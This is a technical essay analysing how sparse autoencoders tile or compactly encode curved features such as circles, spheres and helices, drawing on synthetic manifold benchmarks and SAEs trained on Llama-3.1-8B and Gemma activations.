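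The last column gives the price of a fine tiling. If N latents cover an m-dimensional surface, the distance between neighbours shrinks as N^(−1/m). The excess total activation is proportional to the square of that distance, as on the circle, so it falls as

N^(−2/m)

To halve the excess, the SAE therefore needs 2^(m/2) times as many latents.

Convex geometry confirms this rate. If a plane touches the sphere at the tip of each decoder direction, the N planes enclose the sphere in a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. The polytope's mean width is the average distance between two parallel planes that touch it on opposite sides, and half of this is exactly the average total activation with N latents. On the circle, this gives the earlier formula (N/π) tan(π/N). *Dual volume approximation of the Euclidean ball by polytopes* (Hoehner, Schütt and Werner, 2026) proves upper and lower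 bounds on how far the mean width must exceed the sphere's own. Both are of order N^(−2/(D−1)), which is N^(−2/m). The bounds match only for large N, and the N required grows faster than exponentially with D.

The same rate applies to a TopK SAE with one active latent. Zador's theorem implies that the typical distance to the nearest of N well-placed points falls as N^(−1/m), so the squared distance falls as N^(−2/m). *Asymptotics of the quantization problem on metric measure spaces* (Aydin, 2025) extends the theorem to more general spaces.

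Comparing the helix with the ordinary sphere separates the effects of embedding dimension and intrinsic dimension. Both shapes have an embedding dimension of three, but the helix has an intrinsic dimension of one and the sphere has an intrinsic dimension of two. Tiling can reduce the L1 penalty by similar amounts, 35% on the three-turn helix and 33% on the sphere. But if only one latent fires at a time, reaching a mean squared error of 0.0001 takes 546 latents on the helix and about 20,000 on the sphere. In these examples, the embedding dimension largely determines how much tiling can reduce the penalty, and the intrinsic dimension determines how many latents that reduction requires.

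Intrinsic dimension makes a noticeable difference even with a handful of latents. Twelve evenly spaced latents bring the average total activation down to 1.02 on a circle, but twelve at the corners of an icosahedron bring it down to only 1.19 on the ordinary sphere. In eight dimensions, the 240 E8 roots are an exceptionally even arrangement of directions, yet they still average about 1.30. If the excess over 1 falls as N^(−2/7) beyond 240 latents, reaching an average of 1.10 takes about 11,000 latents. The same average takes about 20 latents on the ordinary sphere and seven on the circle.

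A fixed penalty per active latent gives similar numbers. With a penalty of 0.01, using a single active latent per point does better on average than the subspace code once there are about 18 latents on the circle or about 100 on the ordinary sphere. In eight dimensions, this takes more than 30,000 latents, even though the subspace code is penalized for eight active latents there. An SAE could also use two or three active latents per point, which would make tiling worthwhile with fewer latents in total.

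Tiling quickly becomes impractical as the dimension rises further. *Approximating the Euclidean Ball by Polytopes* (Gorodzha, Hoehner and Kur, 2026) compares polytopes that must stay inside the ball with polytopes that may extend outside it. To fill a fixed share of the ball's volume from inside, a polytope needs a number of corners whose logarithm grows as D log D. Volume is a stricter test than total activation, since a 1% shorter radius loses about D% of the volume, but holding the excess in total activation to a fixed level still takes a number of latents that grows exponentially with D. If the corners may lie outside the ball, the logarithm grows only as √D. An SAE can't place corners there, because its decoder directions must have unit length and so end on the sphere.

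### Trained SAEs on hyperspheres

Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres of several dimensions, one sphere at a time. They used the same ReLU and JumpReLU settings as in their experiments with varying radius.

With both activation rules, the loss kept falling gradually as the SAEs got wider. It took at least 10,000 latents to level off on the higher-dimensional spheres, compared with dozens on the circle. Michaud and colleagues measured how steeply the loss fell on logarithmic axes for ReLU SAEs with between 100 and 10,000 latents. The slope was roughly 0.05 for spheres of dimension 6 to 8, so a hundred times as many latents lowered the loss by only about a fifth.

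The slope of 0.05 is much shallower than the exponent of 2/7, or 0.29, that the rate above gives for the sphere in eight dimensions, because the slope describes the total loss and most of that loss can't fall. On a unit sphere, the loss has the same floor as on the circle, 0.0975 at λ = 0.1. Only the part above this floor follows the N^(−2/m) law.

The E8 arrangement gives a rough check. With ideal activations, the 240 latents have an average loss of about 0.125. If the excess falls at the expected rate, the loss at 10,000 latents is about 0.107. The slope of the total loss between these two sizes is 0.04, close to the measured value. Subtracting 0.0975 from both losses gives a slope of 0.29.

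This agreement shouldn't carry much weight, since the estimate ignores the limits of a one-layer encoder and starts from 240 latents, while the measurement starts from 100. But it does remove the apparent conflict, because the loss curve can be nearly flat while the excess is still shrinking at the full theoretical rate and the SAE keeps putting latents on the sphere.

### How common features compete with rare ones

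Michaud and colleagues measured these slopes for their allocation model, which assigns each latent to the feature it helps most. They adapted the model from Ari Brill's 2024 theory of how neural networks divide their capacity among different parts of the data.

Suppose that a feature occurs on a fraction p of inputs and that its loss falls as n^(−β) when it has n latents. One more latent then lowers the average loss by about

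pβn^(−(1+β))

In the best allocation this gain is the same for every feature, so the number of latents on a feature is proportional to

p^(1/(1+β))

When β is small, the number of latents a feature gets follows its frequency closely. If one circle (β = 2) is a thousand times as common as another, it gets ten times as many latents. With the same difference in frequency, the ratio is 32 for two ordinary spheres (β = 1). For two spheres in eight dimensions, it is about 215 if β is 2/7 and about 720 if β is the measured 0.05.

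Of these last two values, 2/7 is the better one. The floor is the same however many latents a feature has, so it doesn't affect how much the feature would gain from another latent. The slope of 0.05 includes the floor, which makes the competition look more lopsided than it is.

What happens to a wide SAE as a whole also depends on how quickly features become rare. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and first let every feature have the same β. If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the width of the SAE. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

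N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 2/7, an SAE with ten times as many latents represents only about seven times as many features. The rest of the new latents tile common features more finely.

One curved feature is enough to cause this. In a simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold whose loss falls slowly as more latents cover it, and made every other feature a single direction. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and nearly all its other latents went to the manifold.

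Putting β = 2/m into the condition β < α turns it into a condition on intrinsic dimension: a feature can soak up latents in this way only if

m > 2/α

α is hard to estimate. Michaud and colleagues tried to do so from how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope SAEs. Between the 100th and the 10,000th most active latent, firing frequency fell as 1/rank^0.74 in one SAE and 1/rank^0.57 in the other, and they concluded that α might be between 0.5 and 0.7. This seems to be a mistake, because in their model frequency falls as 1/rank^(1 + α), which would make α negative, at about −0.26 and −0.43. Any positive β would then be larger than α, and no manifold would crowd out the rarer features.

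That would be reassuring, but the slopes can't hold for infinitely many features, because an average input would then contain infinitely many of them. The frequencies have to fall faster beyond the measured range. Michaud and colleagues also acknowledge that the firing frequencies are an imperfect guide to the features themselves, partly because tiling splits one common feature into many rarer latents.

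Their other estimate, which they call highly speculative, comes from the scaling laws of language models. If each gain from a larger model comes from learning rarer features, the models' scaling exponents, between 0.07 and 0.34, give the value of α. The threshold for m is then between 6 and 29.

By that estimate, the familiar examples are harmless. Weekdays, years and temperatures have an intrinsic dimension of one, so their β is 2, and colours have about two, so their β is about 1. Each of these features can still take dozens or hundreds of latents, but its share of a very wide SAE shrinks as the SAE grows. Michaud and colleagues were unsure about the effect of ripples, but ripples don't change this, because a rippled curve still has m = 1 and its excess still falls as N^(−2).

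A feature would need at least six intrinsic dimensions to cause the runaway allocation. It would also need a nearly constant strength, because the same SAEs stopped tiling when the radius varied. Nobody has shown that language models contain such features or ruled them out, and a six-dimensional feature would be much harder to recognise in a plot than a circle.

### Dimension and curvature varied separately

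On the spheres, dimension and shape change together. Zaher and colleagues added an experiment to the revised version of "The Geometric Wall" that varies intrinsic dimension and curvature independently. They built 150 synthetic manifolds in a space of 128 dimensions, each in three steps:

1. They drew points uniformly from a cube with d dimensions, where d was a whole number from 4 to 16.
2. They placed the cube flat in the larger space.
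3. They added 256 cosine waves in random directions, which bent the flat cube by an amount that depends on an amplitude a.

They chose values of a between about 0.3 and 5, independently of d, and set a to zero for 13 flat control manifolds. On each manifold they trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents and five widths, from 256 to 4,096 latents. At every width, training ended when the error had stopped improving on all the manifolds, or after 20,000 steps.

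They then summarised each manifold with two numbers: the rate at which the error fell with width, measured as a slope on logarithmic axes, and the error that remained at 4,096 latents. To see what predicts each number, they used R², the share of the variation that a straight-line fit accounts for.

| Predictor | R² for the rate | R² for the error at 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension alone | 0.82 | 0.23 |
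| Curvature amplitude alone | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.76 |

So intrinsic dimension mostly determined how fast extra latents reduced the error, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained. The SAEs reconstructed the flat controls almost perfectly, with an error below 0.00002 of the squared length. This fits the subspace-code account, since 32 active latents are more than enough for a flat cube with at most 16 dimensions.

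These figures come from the 113 curved manifolds with d of at least 7. Zaher and colleagues left out the lower dimensions because 32 active latents can absorb the bending there. Close to any point, a smooth manifold looks like a flat patch with d directions. The first correction to the flat patch is quadratic. It has one term for the square of each coordinate and one for each product of two coordinates, which makes d(d + 1)/2 terms, and each can push the manifold in a new direction. A set of active latents that covers both the patch and its bending therefore has to span up to

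d + d(d + 1)/2

directions. For d = 6 this is 6 + 21 = 27, which fits within 32. For d = 7 it is 7 + 28 = 35, which doesn't. With 32 active latents, the SAE can thus follow a six-dimensional manifold around its bends with a single set of latents over a fairly wide region, while on a seven-dimensional one it has to switch sets sooner. (The count ignores the rule that activations can't be negative, which may use up some of the slack at d = 6.)

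Dimension and curvature are slightly less independent than the design suggests. The cube's diagonal gets longer as d increases, while the wavelength stays the same. Across the cube, the phase of a typical wave has a standard deviation of √(d/3) radians, which is 1.2 for d = 4 and 2.3 for d = 16. At the same amplitude, a higher-dimensional manifold therefore spans more of each wave. This may partly explain why dimension also predicts some of the remaining error.

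### Whether there is a wall

The paper's title refers to an error that no number of latents can remove, which Zaher and colleagues called irreducible in their original abstract. In the revised version, they say more cautiously that extra width reduces the error only slowly over the widths that anyone can train, and they leave open whether it remains at infinite width. They still argue in an appendix that it does, because 32 active latents span a flat subspace and the manifold curves away from it.

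That argument is incomplete because an SAE can use a different subspace at every point. If the decoder directions are dense enough, one of them points almost exactly at any given datapoint, and a single active latent can reconstruct that point with almost no error. On a smooth manifold without noise, the error therefore goes to zero as the SAE gets wider, at least with an ideal encoder.

The experiment doesn't need a wall to explain its results. On a curve, the error with two active latents was κ²h⁴/120, where h is the spacing and κ the curvature. On a d-dimensional manifold, d + 1 neighbouring latents can likewise match the flat patch between them, and the squared error is again proportional to the curvature squared times h⁴. Since h shrinks as N^(−1/d), the error falls as

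curvature² × N^(−4/d)

In the error formula, dimension sets the exponent and curvature sets the factor in front, as Zaher and colleagues found. Going from 256 to 4,096 latents would cut the error to about a fifth for d = 7 but only to a half for d = 16. The formula is only a guide at d = 16, because 4,096 latents amount to fewer than two along each dimension, so the spacing between them is not small.

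A similar exponent appears in earlier work on neural networks in general. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed that a network's loss falls as a power of its number of parameters, with an exponent of about 4/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. They confirmed this with small networks trained to imitate random ones, a setup that let them vary d. When the widths tested span only a factor of 16, a loss that falls this slowly can easily be mistaken for one that has reached a floor.

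In Gemma Scope, Zaher and colleagues could observe geometry but not control it. They used 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and estimated for each layer how quickly the error fell with width at 50 active latents. The curvature of the layer's activations alone accounted for 98% of the variation between layers in the smaller model and 93% in the larger, and a fit to one model predicted the other nearly as well as a fit to its own data. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together also predicted blocks of layers left out of the fit, with R² of 0.83 and 0.96, where formulas based on depth alone failed. Curvature's strength as a predictor of the rate may not contradict the synthetic experiment, because most layers have only two widths in common, too few to tell a slow rate from a high error floor. At three layers of the smaller model with more widths, fits without a floor gave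 rates that fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose, while fits with a floor gave rates between 0.38 and 0.40. These measurements describe whole activations, each combining many features, with an intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 26 at the layers with the most widths. They show that geometry affects how well SAEs scale, but not how many latents any single curved feature receives.

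## Forty-eight known shapes mixed together

Nobody has a full list of the features in a language model's activations, so it is hard to check how an SAE has encoded them. Bhalla and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from shapes they chose, adding several shapes together in every input. They trained TopK SAEs with different values of k and looked at which latents encoded each shape.

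### The mixture

The shapes are line segments, circles, flat disks, spheres, tori (the surface of a doughnut), Möbius strips (a band with a half twist), Swiss rolls and helices. Each kind comes in six versions, and each of the 48 versions lies in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Bhalla and colleagues centred every shape on its mean and rescaled it to a typical length of one, so that no shape would dominate the loss. After rescaling, the six circles differ only in orientation, as do the six segments, the six disks and the six spheres. The benchmark therefore has at most 28 different shapes, though an SAE still has to learn all 48 subspaces.

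Each input was the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise. The SAEs had 512 latents and no encoder offset. They were trained on two million inputs at nine values of k between 3 and 25. The loss was the absolute reconstruction error rather than the squared error, plus a term to revive latents that never fired.

A segment has one embedding dimension, and a circle or disk has two. Bhalla and colleagues count four for a torus and three for each of the other kinds, so the 48 shapes have 126 dimensions in total. Subspace codes with a positive and a negative latent for every coordinate would take 252 latents. That is about half of those available, so a shortage of latents would not explain an SAE's failure to learn compact codes here.

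### The smallest code for one shape

Bhalla and colleagues' definition of capture allows a shape only D latents, where D is its embedding dimension. With non-negative activations, a closed curve around the origin needs D + 1. Non-negative combinations of D independent directions all lie on one side of some flat boundary through the origin, but a curve that surrounds the origin has points on both sides. All 48 shapes also need D + 1 latents, because each is centred on its mean and so has points on both sides of any such boundary.

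Mathematicians call a set of directions a positive basis if its non-negative combinations fill the space and every direction is needed to do so. *The Characterization of Finite Elasticities* (2020) gives D + 1 as the minimum size in D dimensions. A lemma in *Exact Risk Ratios for Weighted Data Selection in Linear Regression* (2026) gives 2D as the maximum, which only sets made of opposite pairs reach.

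A circle needs at least three latents, 120 degrees apart. In practice the number is four, because a one-layer encoder can't compute the right activations for three latents, for the same reason it fails with more than four.

The TopK rule in this benchmark allows negative activations, but this makes little difference because the k largest scores are almost always positive.

### Three measurements

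The main measurement, restricted R², tests whether a few latents are enough for one shape:

1. Take the test inputs that contain the shape, and record the part of each input that the shape contributed.
2. Pick the decoder direction that explains most of the variation in those contributions, remove what it explains, and repeat until there are n directions.
3. Keep the activations that the SAE gave to those n latents, set all others to zero, and decode.
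4. Compare the result with the shape's true contribution. R² is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if the result is no better than always guessing the average.

Bhalla and colleagues computed this for n from about D − 2 to D + 2 and counted a value near 1 at n = D as compact capture.

A perfect four-latent code for a circle would fail this test. With n = 2, the procedure picks one horizontal and one vertical latent, such as "right" and "up". These reconstruct the positive part of each coordinate but lose the negative part, so R² is 0.5. Raising n may not help. Once the procedure has removed the horizontal component, "left" explains no further variance, so the third and fourth picks are more or less arbitrary. Restricted R² is still useful for comparing SAEs, but a value around one half could mean either a badly fragmented shape or a perfect subspace code.

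A later experiment by some of the same researchers avoids this problem. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) mixed 128 shapes in 128 dimensions, again four at a time. Their TopK SAE had signed activations, so two latents could cover a circle. Using the D best latents for each shape, it reached an average R² of about 0.53, against 0.99 for a method given the active subspaces. A lack of negative activations can't explain that gap, so the fragmentation seems real. But curvature may not cause all of it. The shapes have about 238 dimensions in total, nearly twice as many as the space, and the average combines the curved shapes with simple segments, which make up half of the set.

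Bhalla and colleagues' second measurement, support size, is the number of latents that fire on at least 10% of a shape's points, after discarding the weakest tenth of each latent's activations. The 10% cutoff excludes latents that belong to other shapes, because each other shape is present in only 3/47 of these inputs, or 6.4%. But it can also exclude the shape's own latents if they tile it finely. If ten latents divide a circle equally without overlap, each fires on 10% of the points, or 9% after the discard, and the support size is zero. Tiling this fine could easily occur, since splitting 512 latents equally among 48 shapes would give each shape about 10.7.

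The third is receptive-field spread, which measures how widely a latent fires. It is the average distance between the points where the latent fires, divided by the average distance between all points on the shape. Bhalla and colleagues take the median over the shape's latents. A value near 0 means latents fire on tight clusters of points, and 1 means they fire evenly all over the shape. On a circle, the perfect four-latent code would score about 0.67, because each latent fires on at most half the circle. A code that splits the circle into eight disjoint pieces would score about 0.18.

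### From shattering to dilution

As k rose, the way the SAEs covered the shapes changed in three stages. At low k, they shattered the shapes, with latents covering small, nearly disjoint pieces, so moving along a shape meant switching from one latent to the next. At intermediate k, compact groups of latents came closest to covering whole shapes. High k led to dilution, in which several latents fired at each point and the active set changed gradually along the shape. Many of these latents were redundant with others in the same region, and the total number could be ten times the embedding dimension.

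Goodfire describes dilution as conceptually between the other two, since its latents are shared between points more than in shattering and less than in a subspace code. However, dilution comes last when the three are ordered by k.

To find out which latents belong together, Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which gives every pair of latents a coupling. After accounting for all the other latents, the coupling is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues expect positive couplings throughout a subspace code, negative ones in a shattered shape and a mixture under dilution. They could recover groups of latents for individual shapes even outside the compact regime.

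Opposite pairs complicate this test too. In the four-latent circle code, "right" and "left" never fire together, and neither do "up" and "down", so two of the six pairs should have negative couplings and the other four positive ones. Bhalla and colleagues average the signs into a score between −1 and 1, and this code would get only 1/3.

The paper also places the compact regime at two different values of k. Capture is best near k = 4, according to the caption to the main synthetic results, but an appendix reports the cleanest groups at k of about 8 to 16. It adds that at low k, different shapes share latents and the groups are hard to separate. The two values needn't match, because capture measures how well a few latents reconstruct a shape, while the groups depend on which latents fire together. Still, subspace codes are surprising at k = 4, given the number of available slots.

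### Counting slots

A subspace code needs D active latents at almost every point of a shape. Four random shapes therefore need 10.5 slots on average, with a range from 4 (four segments) to 16 (four tori). Counting the combinations of shapes gives the share of inputs for which k slots are enough.

| k | Slots per active shape | Inputs with enough slots for four subspace codes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | none |
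| 4 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 12% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 49% |
| 14 | 3.5 | 99.7% |
| 16 or more | 4 or more | all |

(The formula Bhalla and colleagues print for the torus looks like an ordinary doughnut, which has three embedding dimensions, and Fel and colleagues list it that way. With three, the shares at k = 8 and k = 10 rise to 14% and 61%.)

At k = 4 there is one slot for each active shape, and this is where tiling helps most. Suppose the four active shapes are all circles in perpendicular planes. If the SAE uses two slots on each of two circles and leaves out the other two, the squared error is 2. If it uses one slot per circle, the total error is 0.73 when each circle has four latents to choose from and 0.13 when each has ten. The 512 latents are enough for ten per shape, so at this k reconstruction error strongly favors shattering.

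At k = 3 there are fewer slots than shapes, so the SAE has to omit a shape or use one latent for two. This may explain the shared latents reported in the appendix at low k.

Fel and colleagues likewise argue that as any limit on the number of active latents tightens, the best solution covers each shape with many single directions. The same implicit penalty for using a TopK slot applies here, where every curved feature competes with three others for slots.

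The count supports the appendix's range of 8 to 16 over k = 4. A sharp change at 10 or 11 is unlikely, partly because the shapes' subspaces overlap. If latents score inputs by plain dot products, the latents for absent shapes get random scores of typical size 0.18, and the largest of several hundred is around 0.5. Many coordinates of shapes that are present are smaller than that and would lose their slots. In principle, a linear encoder could remove this interference completely, since 126 dimensions fit into 128, but the fit is so tight that it would need very large weights.

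### Why spare slots don't produce compact codes

Fel and colleagues extend their argument to dilution, but it fits poorly there because dilution appears at high k, where slots are plentiful. At k = 25, an average input has 14.5 more slots than four subspace codes need, so using fewer would not help the SAE.

When a sparse autoencoder has more latents than it needs, the loss differs little between accurate codes. The eight-latent example from the L1 calculation, which combines two overlapping four-latent codes, is a small case of dilution. It reconstructs a circle as well as four latents do, so switching to the smaller code wouldn't lower the loss.

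Some features of the setup may even work against compact codes. TopK selects k latents for every input, even when the input needs fewer, and overlap between the shapes gives the surplus latents non-zero scores. These latents add error unless training makes them useful, and an easy way to do that is to have them help reconstruct what existing latents already represent. The extra loss term also revives dead latents, whereas compact codes would leave about 260 latents unused. The published measurements don't separate these causes.

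In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found a similar asymmetry with one-dimensional features. They trained SAEs on 50 perpendicular features, 11 of which were active on average, and varied the average number of active latents.

With five active latents, the trained SAE mixed correlated features into the same latents. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true features at the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that in this situation training moves away from the true features even if it starts from them. With 18 active latents, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were correct, and the researchers found no comparable pressure towards the wrong solution.

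They then changed the limit during training. When it fell from 20 to 11, the SAE ended with the correct features, but when it rose from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong. The parallel isn't exact, because their features were correlated and had no curvature. But it suggests a simple experiment on the 48 shapes, which is to start at k = 25 and gradually lower k to about 12. If dilution is only a result of spare slots, the redundant latents should drop out and leave compact codes. If the shapes stay fragmented, something else in training must be keeping the redundant latents.

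### The subspace recovery theorem

Bhalla and colleagues also prove a theorem about when compact capture occurs. It uses the coherence μ of a dictionary, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions. Suppose that a shape lies in a D-dimensional subspace, that D of the decoder directions span exactly this subspace, and that

μ < 1/(2D − 1)

If the SAE reconstructs the shape with error at most ε, those D latents alone reconstruct it with error of the same order.

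The condition on μ comes from *Greed is Good*, in which Tropp (2004) studied when an algorithm can find the correct sparse combination of known directions. The theorem therefore assumes that orthogonal matching pursuit computes the activations. This assumption matters because many combinations of 512 directions in 128 dimensions can produce the same vector, so another encoder could reach a low error with different latents.

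The larger gap is that the theorem starts from a dictionary that already contains the D spanning latents, so it provides no evidence that an SAE will learn them in training or that they give a lower loss than a tiling.

The low-coherence condition also rules out the alternatives in advance. For a circle, μ has to be below 1/3, so the lines along any two latent directions must be more than 70.5 degrees apart. Among any three lines through the origin of a plane, two are at most 60 degrees apart, so the plane can hold only two latents. A 24-latent tiling is far from meeting the condition, because its neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of 0.97.

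The theorem also doesn't cover subspace codes with non-negative activations. The Welch bound, which *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* states in a general form, gives the lowest coherence that a set of directions can have. For D + 1 directions in D dimensions, the minimum needed here, the bound is 1/D, which is above the theorem's limit of 1/(2D − 1) whenever D is at least 2. Opposite pairs of directions have an even higher coherence of 1. For curved shapes around the origin, the theorem therefore describes signed latents, which standard SAEs don't have.

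Finally, the theorem covers only one shape at a time. The natural extension to a sum of four shapes would replace D with their total dimension. But 512 directions in 128 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.077, so the condition can hold for a total of at most seven dimensions, and only 4% of the benchmark's inputs have a total that low. Tropp's condition is a worst-case one, and Herzet, Soussen and colleagues (2012), in *Coherence-based Partial Exact Recovery Condition for OMP/OLS*, relax it for searches whose first choices are known to be correct. Matching pursuit might therefore separate the shapes in many of the other inputs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

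## Curved features in Llama-3.1-8B

The true shapes of features in a language model are unknown, but prompts can vary one quantity, such as a temperature, while the rest of the sentence stays the same. Bhalla and colleagues used such prompts to trace curves in Llama-3.1-8B, then examined how five types of SAE encoded them. They concluded that the SAEs dilute the curves, spreading each one over many overlapping latents. The evidence for overlap is fairly good, but it is little help in judging which type of SAE covers a curve with the narrowest latents.

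### The curves and the SAEs

All the activations come from layer 19 of the model's 32 layers, at the last token of each prompt. These are the five main curves:

| Feature | Shape | Prompts | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | circle | 420 | "It's … on …" (a time and a day) |
| Years | helix | 199 | "The date is …" |
| Colours | bowl-shaped surface | about 900 | "The hex code … is for the color" |
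| Temperature | line | 150 | "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" |
| Age | line | 99 | "They are … years old." |

Temperature and age are lines in the sense that they have two ends, but both bend in activation space.

The five types of SAE were L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in nested groups, and each smaller group must reconstruct the input on its own. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, which is 8 or 16 times the number of entries in the activation vector. All types except L1 had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active latents.

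Bhalla and colleagues kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in held-out activations. Sixteen of the 25 SAEs they list passed. The table gives the variance explained by the SAEs with 32,768 latents.

| Type | 64 active | 128 active | 256 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.852 | 0.861 | 0.862 |
| BatchTopK | 0.858 | 0.858 | 0.883 |
| JumpReLU | 0.841 | 0.846 | 0.867 |
| Matryoshka | 0.847 | 0.851 | 0.875 |

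For the L1 SAEs, the paper lists the penalty weight λ instead of the number of active latents. Only two of the five passed, both with 65,536 latents. One had λ = 0.03 and explained 0.867 of the variance, and the other had λ = 0.1 and explained 0.961. This is odd because a heavier penalty should make the reconstruction worse. The second SAE may have far more active latents than any of the others, but we can't tell from λ alone.

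Some of the SAEs may also have needed more training. At the same number of active latents, the TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents explained slightly less variance than those with 32,768. A wider SAE can always match a narrower one if its extra latents stay unused, so training had evidently not reached the best solution for the wider SAEs.

### How many latents a curve needs

The main test is again restricted R², the share of a curve's variation that a few chosen latents reconstruct. In Llama, the score kept rising as Bhalla and colleagues added latents, and it levelled off only when the number of latents was well above each curve's embedding dimension. They take this as evidence against a compact code.

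The conclusion is plausible, but two other things could produce the same result. First, even a perfect subspace code would score badly, as with the synthetic shapes. Second, the prompts can vary in more than the intended quantity. The weekday prompts include a time, and Gupta and colleagues found that in similar prompts the largest component of variation encoded the clock time. The weekday circle lay in the second and third components, and 99.8% of the variation between hours was outside its plane. If the variance to be explained includes the time, an SAE needs extra latents for it even if its code for the days is compact.

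Bhalla and colleagues averaged the scores over curves and SAE types. Averaging over types hides exactly the difference that the toy cases predict.

### What single latents respond to

Adding more latents to the reconstruction brought it closer to each curve in roughly straight pieces, with each latent covering a local region. Plots of the ten strongest latents in each SAE show smooth, overlapping ranges along the years. On the temperature curve, for example, Goodfire reports that a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and a latent for extreme heat at the other.

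Limited ranges are what tiling predicts, but a subspace code can have them too. Suppose that temperature follows a parabola, with points (t, t²) and t spread evenly from −1 to 1. After centring, the second coordinate is t² − 1/3. A subspace code has four latents:

- One latent fires when t is positive, which is the warm half.
- One fires when t is negative, which is the cold half.
- One fires when t² is above 1/3, which happens at both ends.
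- One fires when t² is below 1/3, which is the middle 58% of the range.

Plots of these four latents would show one for cold, one for heat and one for mild weather, even though the four together form a compact code for the whole plane. The width of the ranges is therefore more informative than their existence. Latents that each fire on a tenth of the curve would be strong evidence of tiling, but latents that fire on half of it would not. Bhalla and colleagues measured these widths for their synthetic shapes, but for Llama they plot individual latents.

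Llama 3's tokenizer splits a four-digit year after the third digit, so the last token of "1987" is "7", and the activation comes from that token. The latents that fire every tenth year may therefore simply respond to the last digit. If so, they don't tile a continuous curve any more than seven latents for the seven days of the week do.

A comparison between SAEs gives better support for dilution. Bhalla and colleagues tested whether different SAEs had learned the same latents using optimal transport, which pairs two sets of points with the least total mismatch. The decoder directions matched poorly. The activations matched only slightly better on random text, but they matched well on inputs from a single curve. So the SAEs encoded similar information about where a point lies on the curve, but with different latents. We would expect this if many overlapping codes reconstruct a curve about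 equally well and have nearly the same loss.

### L1 and TopK on the days circle

The paper compares types of sparse autoencoder by mapping the space around the days of the week and colouring each point by its most active latent. TopK produced angular regions, while L1 produced straighter cuts. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this difference to the assumptions built into each type.

The maps can't show which type of SAE tiles more finely. In both an L1 and a TopK SAE, the most active latent is the one with the highest score, so the activation rule doesn't directly affect the colour. Any difference between the maps must come from the trained weights and offsets.

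The maps also show only the strongest latent at each point. For the four-latent code on a circle, the map would show four 90-degree sectors, although each latent fires on half the circle. Four latents that fire on separate 90-degree arcs would produce the same map.

### The missing comparison between penalties

A fair test of the penalties would train L1, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of equal width on the same layer of one model, using the same data. It would then count how many latents each SAE uses on a given curve and measure how much of the curve each latent covers. It would also have to match both sparsity and reconstruction, which is hard because L1 SAEs usually reconstruct less well at the same number of active latents. The simplest solution is to compare the SAEs twice, once at equal sparsity and once at equal reconstruction error.

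No published study seems to have done this. The Llama SAEs would allow most of it, since four types of SAE, each with 32,768 latents and a target of 256 active latents, explain similar shares of the variance (86% to 88%). Measuring the average number of active latents in the L1 SAEs would show whether any of them can be included in the comparison.

The figures for these SAEs also give a rough idea of how much tiling to expect. Going from 64 to 256 active latents raised the variance explained by 1.0 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the type. Each extra active latent therefore explained about another 0.005% to 0.015% of the variance on average. This estimates the implicit penalty for each active latent, which μ represents in JumpReLU training.

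Suppose that a circle of constant radius contributes 1% of the variance on inputs where it appears. The sparsity penalty μ, relative to the circle's size, is then 0.005 to 0.015. The earlier formula, π/√(3μ), implies that using one active latent becomes better on average than using two once the circle has about 15 to 26 latents. Competition from other features, variation in strength and incomplete training could change this range, but it suggests that a tiling of a prominent circle in Llama would have tens of latents rather than thousands.

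The closest thing to a side-by-side test of the penalties uses synthetic data. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) placed a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions, with 5% noise. They trained ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 256 latents each, and the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs kept four latents active per input. In all three types, the latents fired on limited stretches of the circle and the helix. The plots don't give the number of latents per curve, so we can't use them to rank the penalties.

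TopK still tiled the circle, even though the loss barely favors a tiling when four latents can be active. This may be because the SAE starts with 256 random directions, so different latents already score highest at different points on the circle, and the loss may not have favored changing this. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that extra directions lower the L1 loss when the activations are ideal, but they state that the proof doesn't cover TopK.

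A larger experiment by Dalili and Mahdavi gave the opposite result. Each input combined four of 256 features, which had between 1 and 16 dimensions, and the TopK SAE had 4,096 latents. They counted the latents that supplied 90% of the squared length of each feature's reconstruction.

| Dimensions of the feature | Latents with 64 active | Latents with 32 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
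| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 |

With 64 active latents, every count is close to twice the dimension, the size of a subspace code. Four features with 16 dimensions each need exactly 64 active latents, so this SAE always had enough. With 32 active latents, the largest features split across hundreds of latents, and the variance explained within their subspaces fell from 93% to 47%. This is good evidence that having too few active latents can fragment features under TopK.

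Plentiful slots may not be enough to produce compact codes in Llama. If the 256 features average about eight dimensions, their subspace codes need roughly 4,100 latents, almost exactly the number available, so the SAE would have had no spare latents for redundant coverage. In the benchmark with 48 shapes, about half the latents were spare, and a large k led to dilution.

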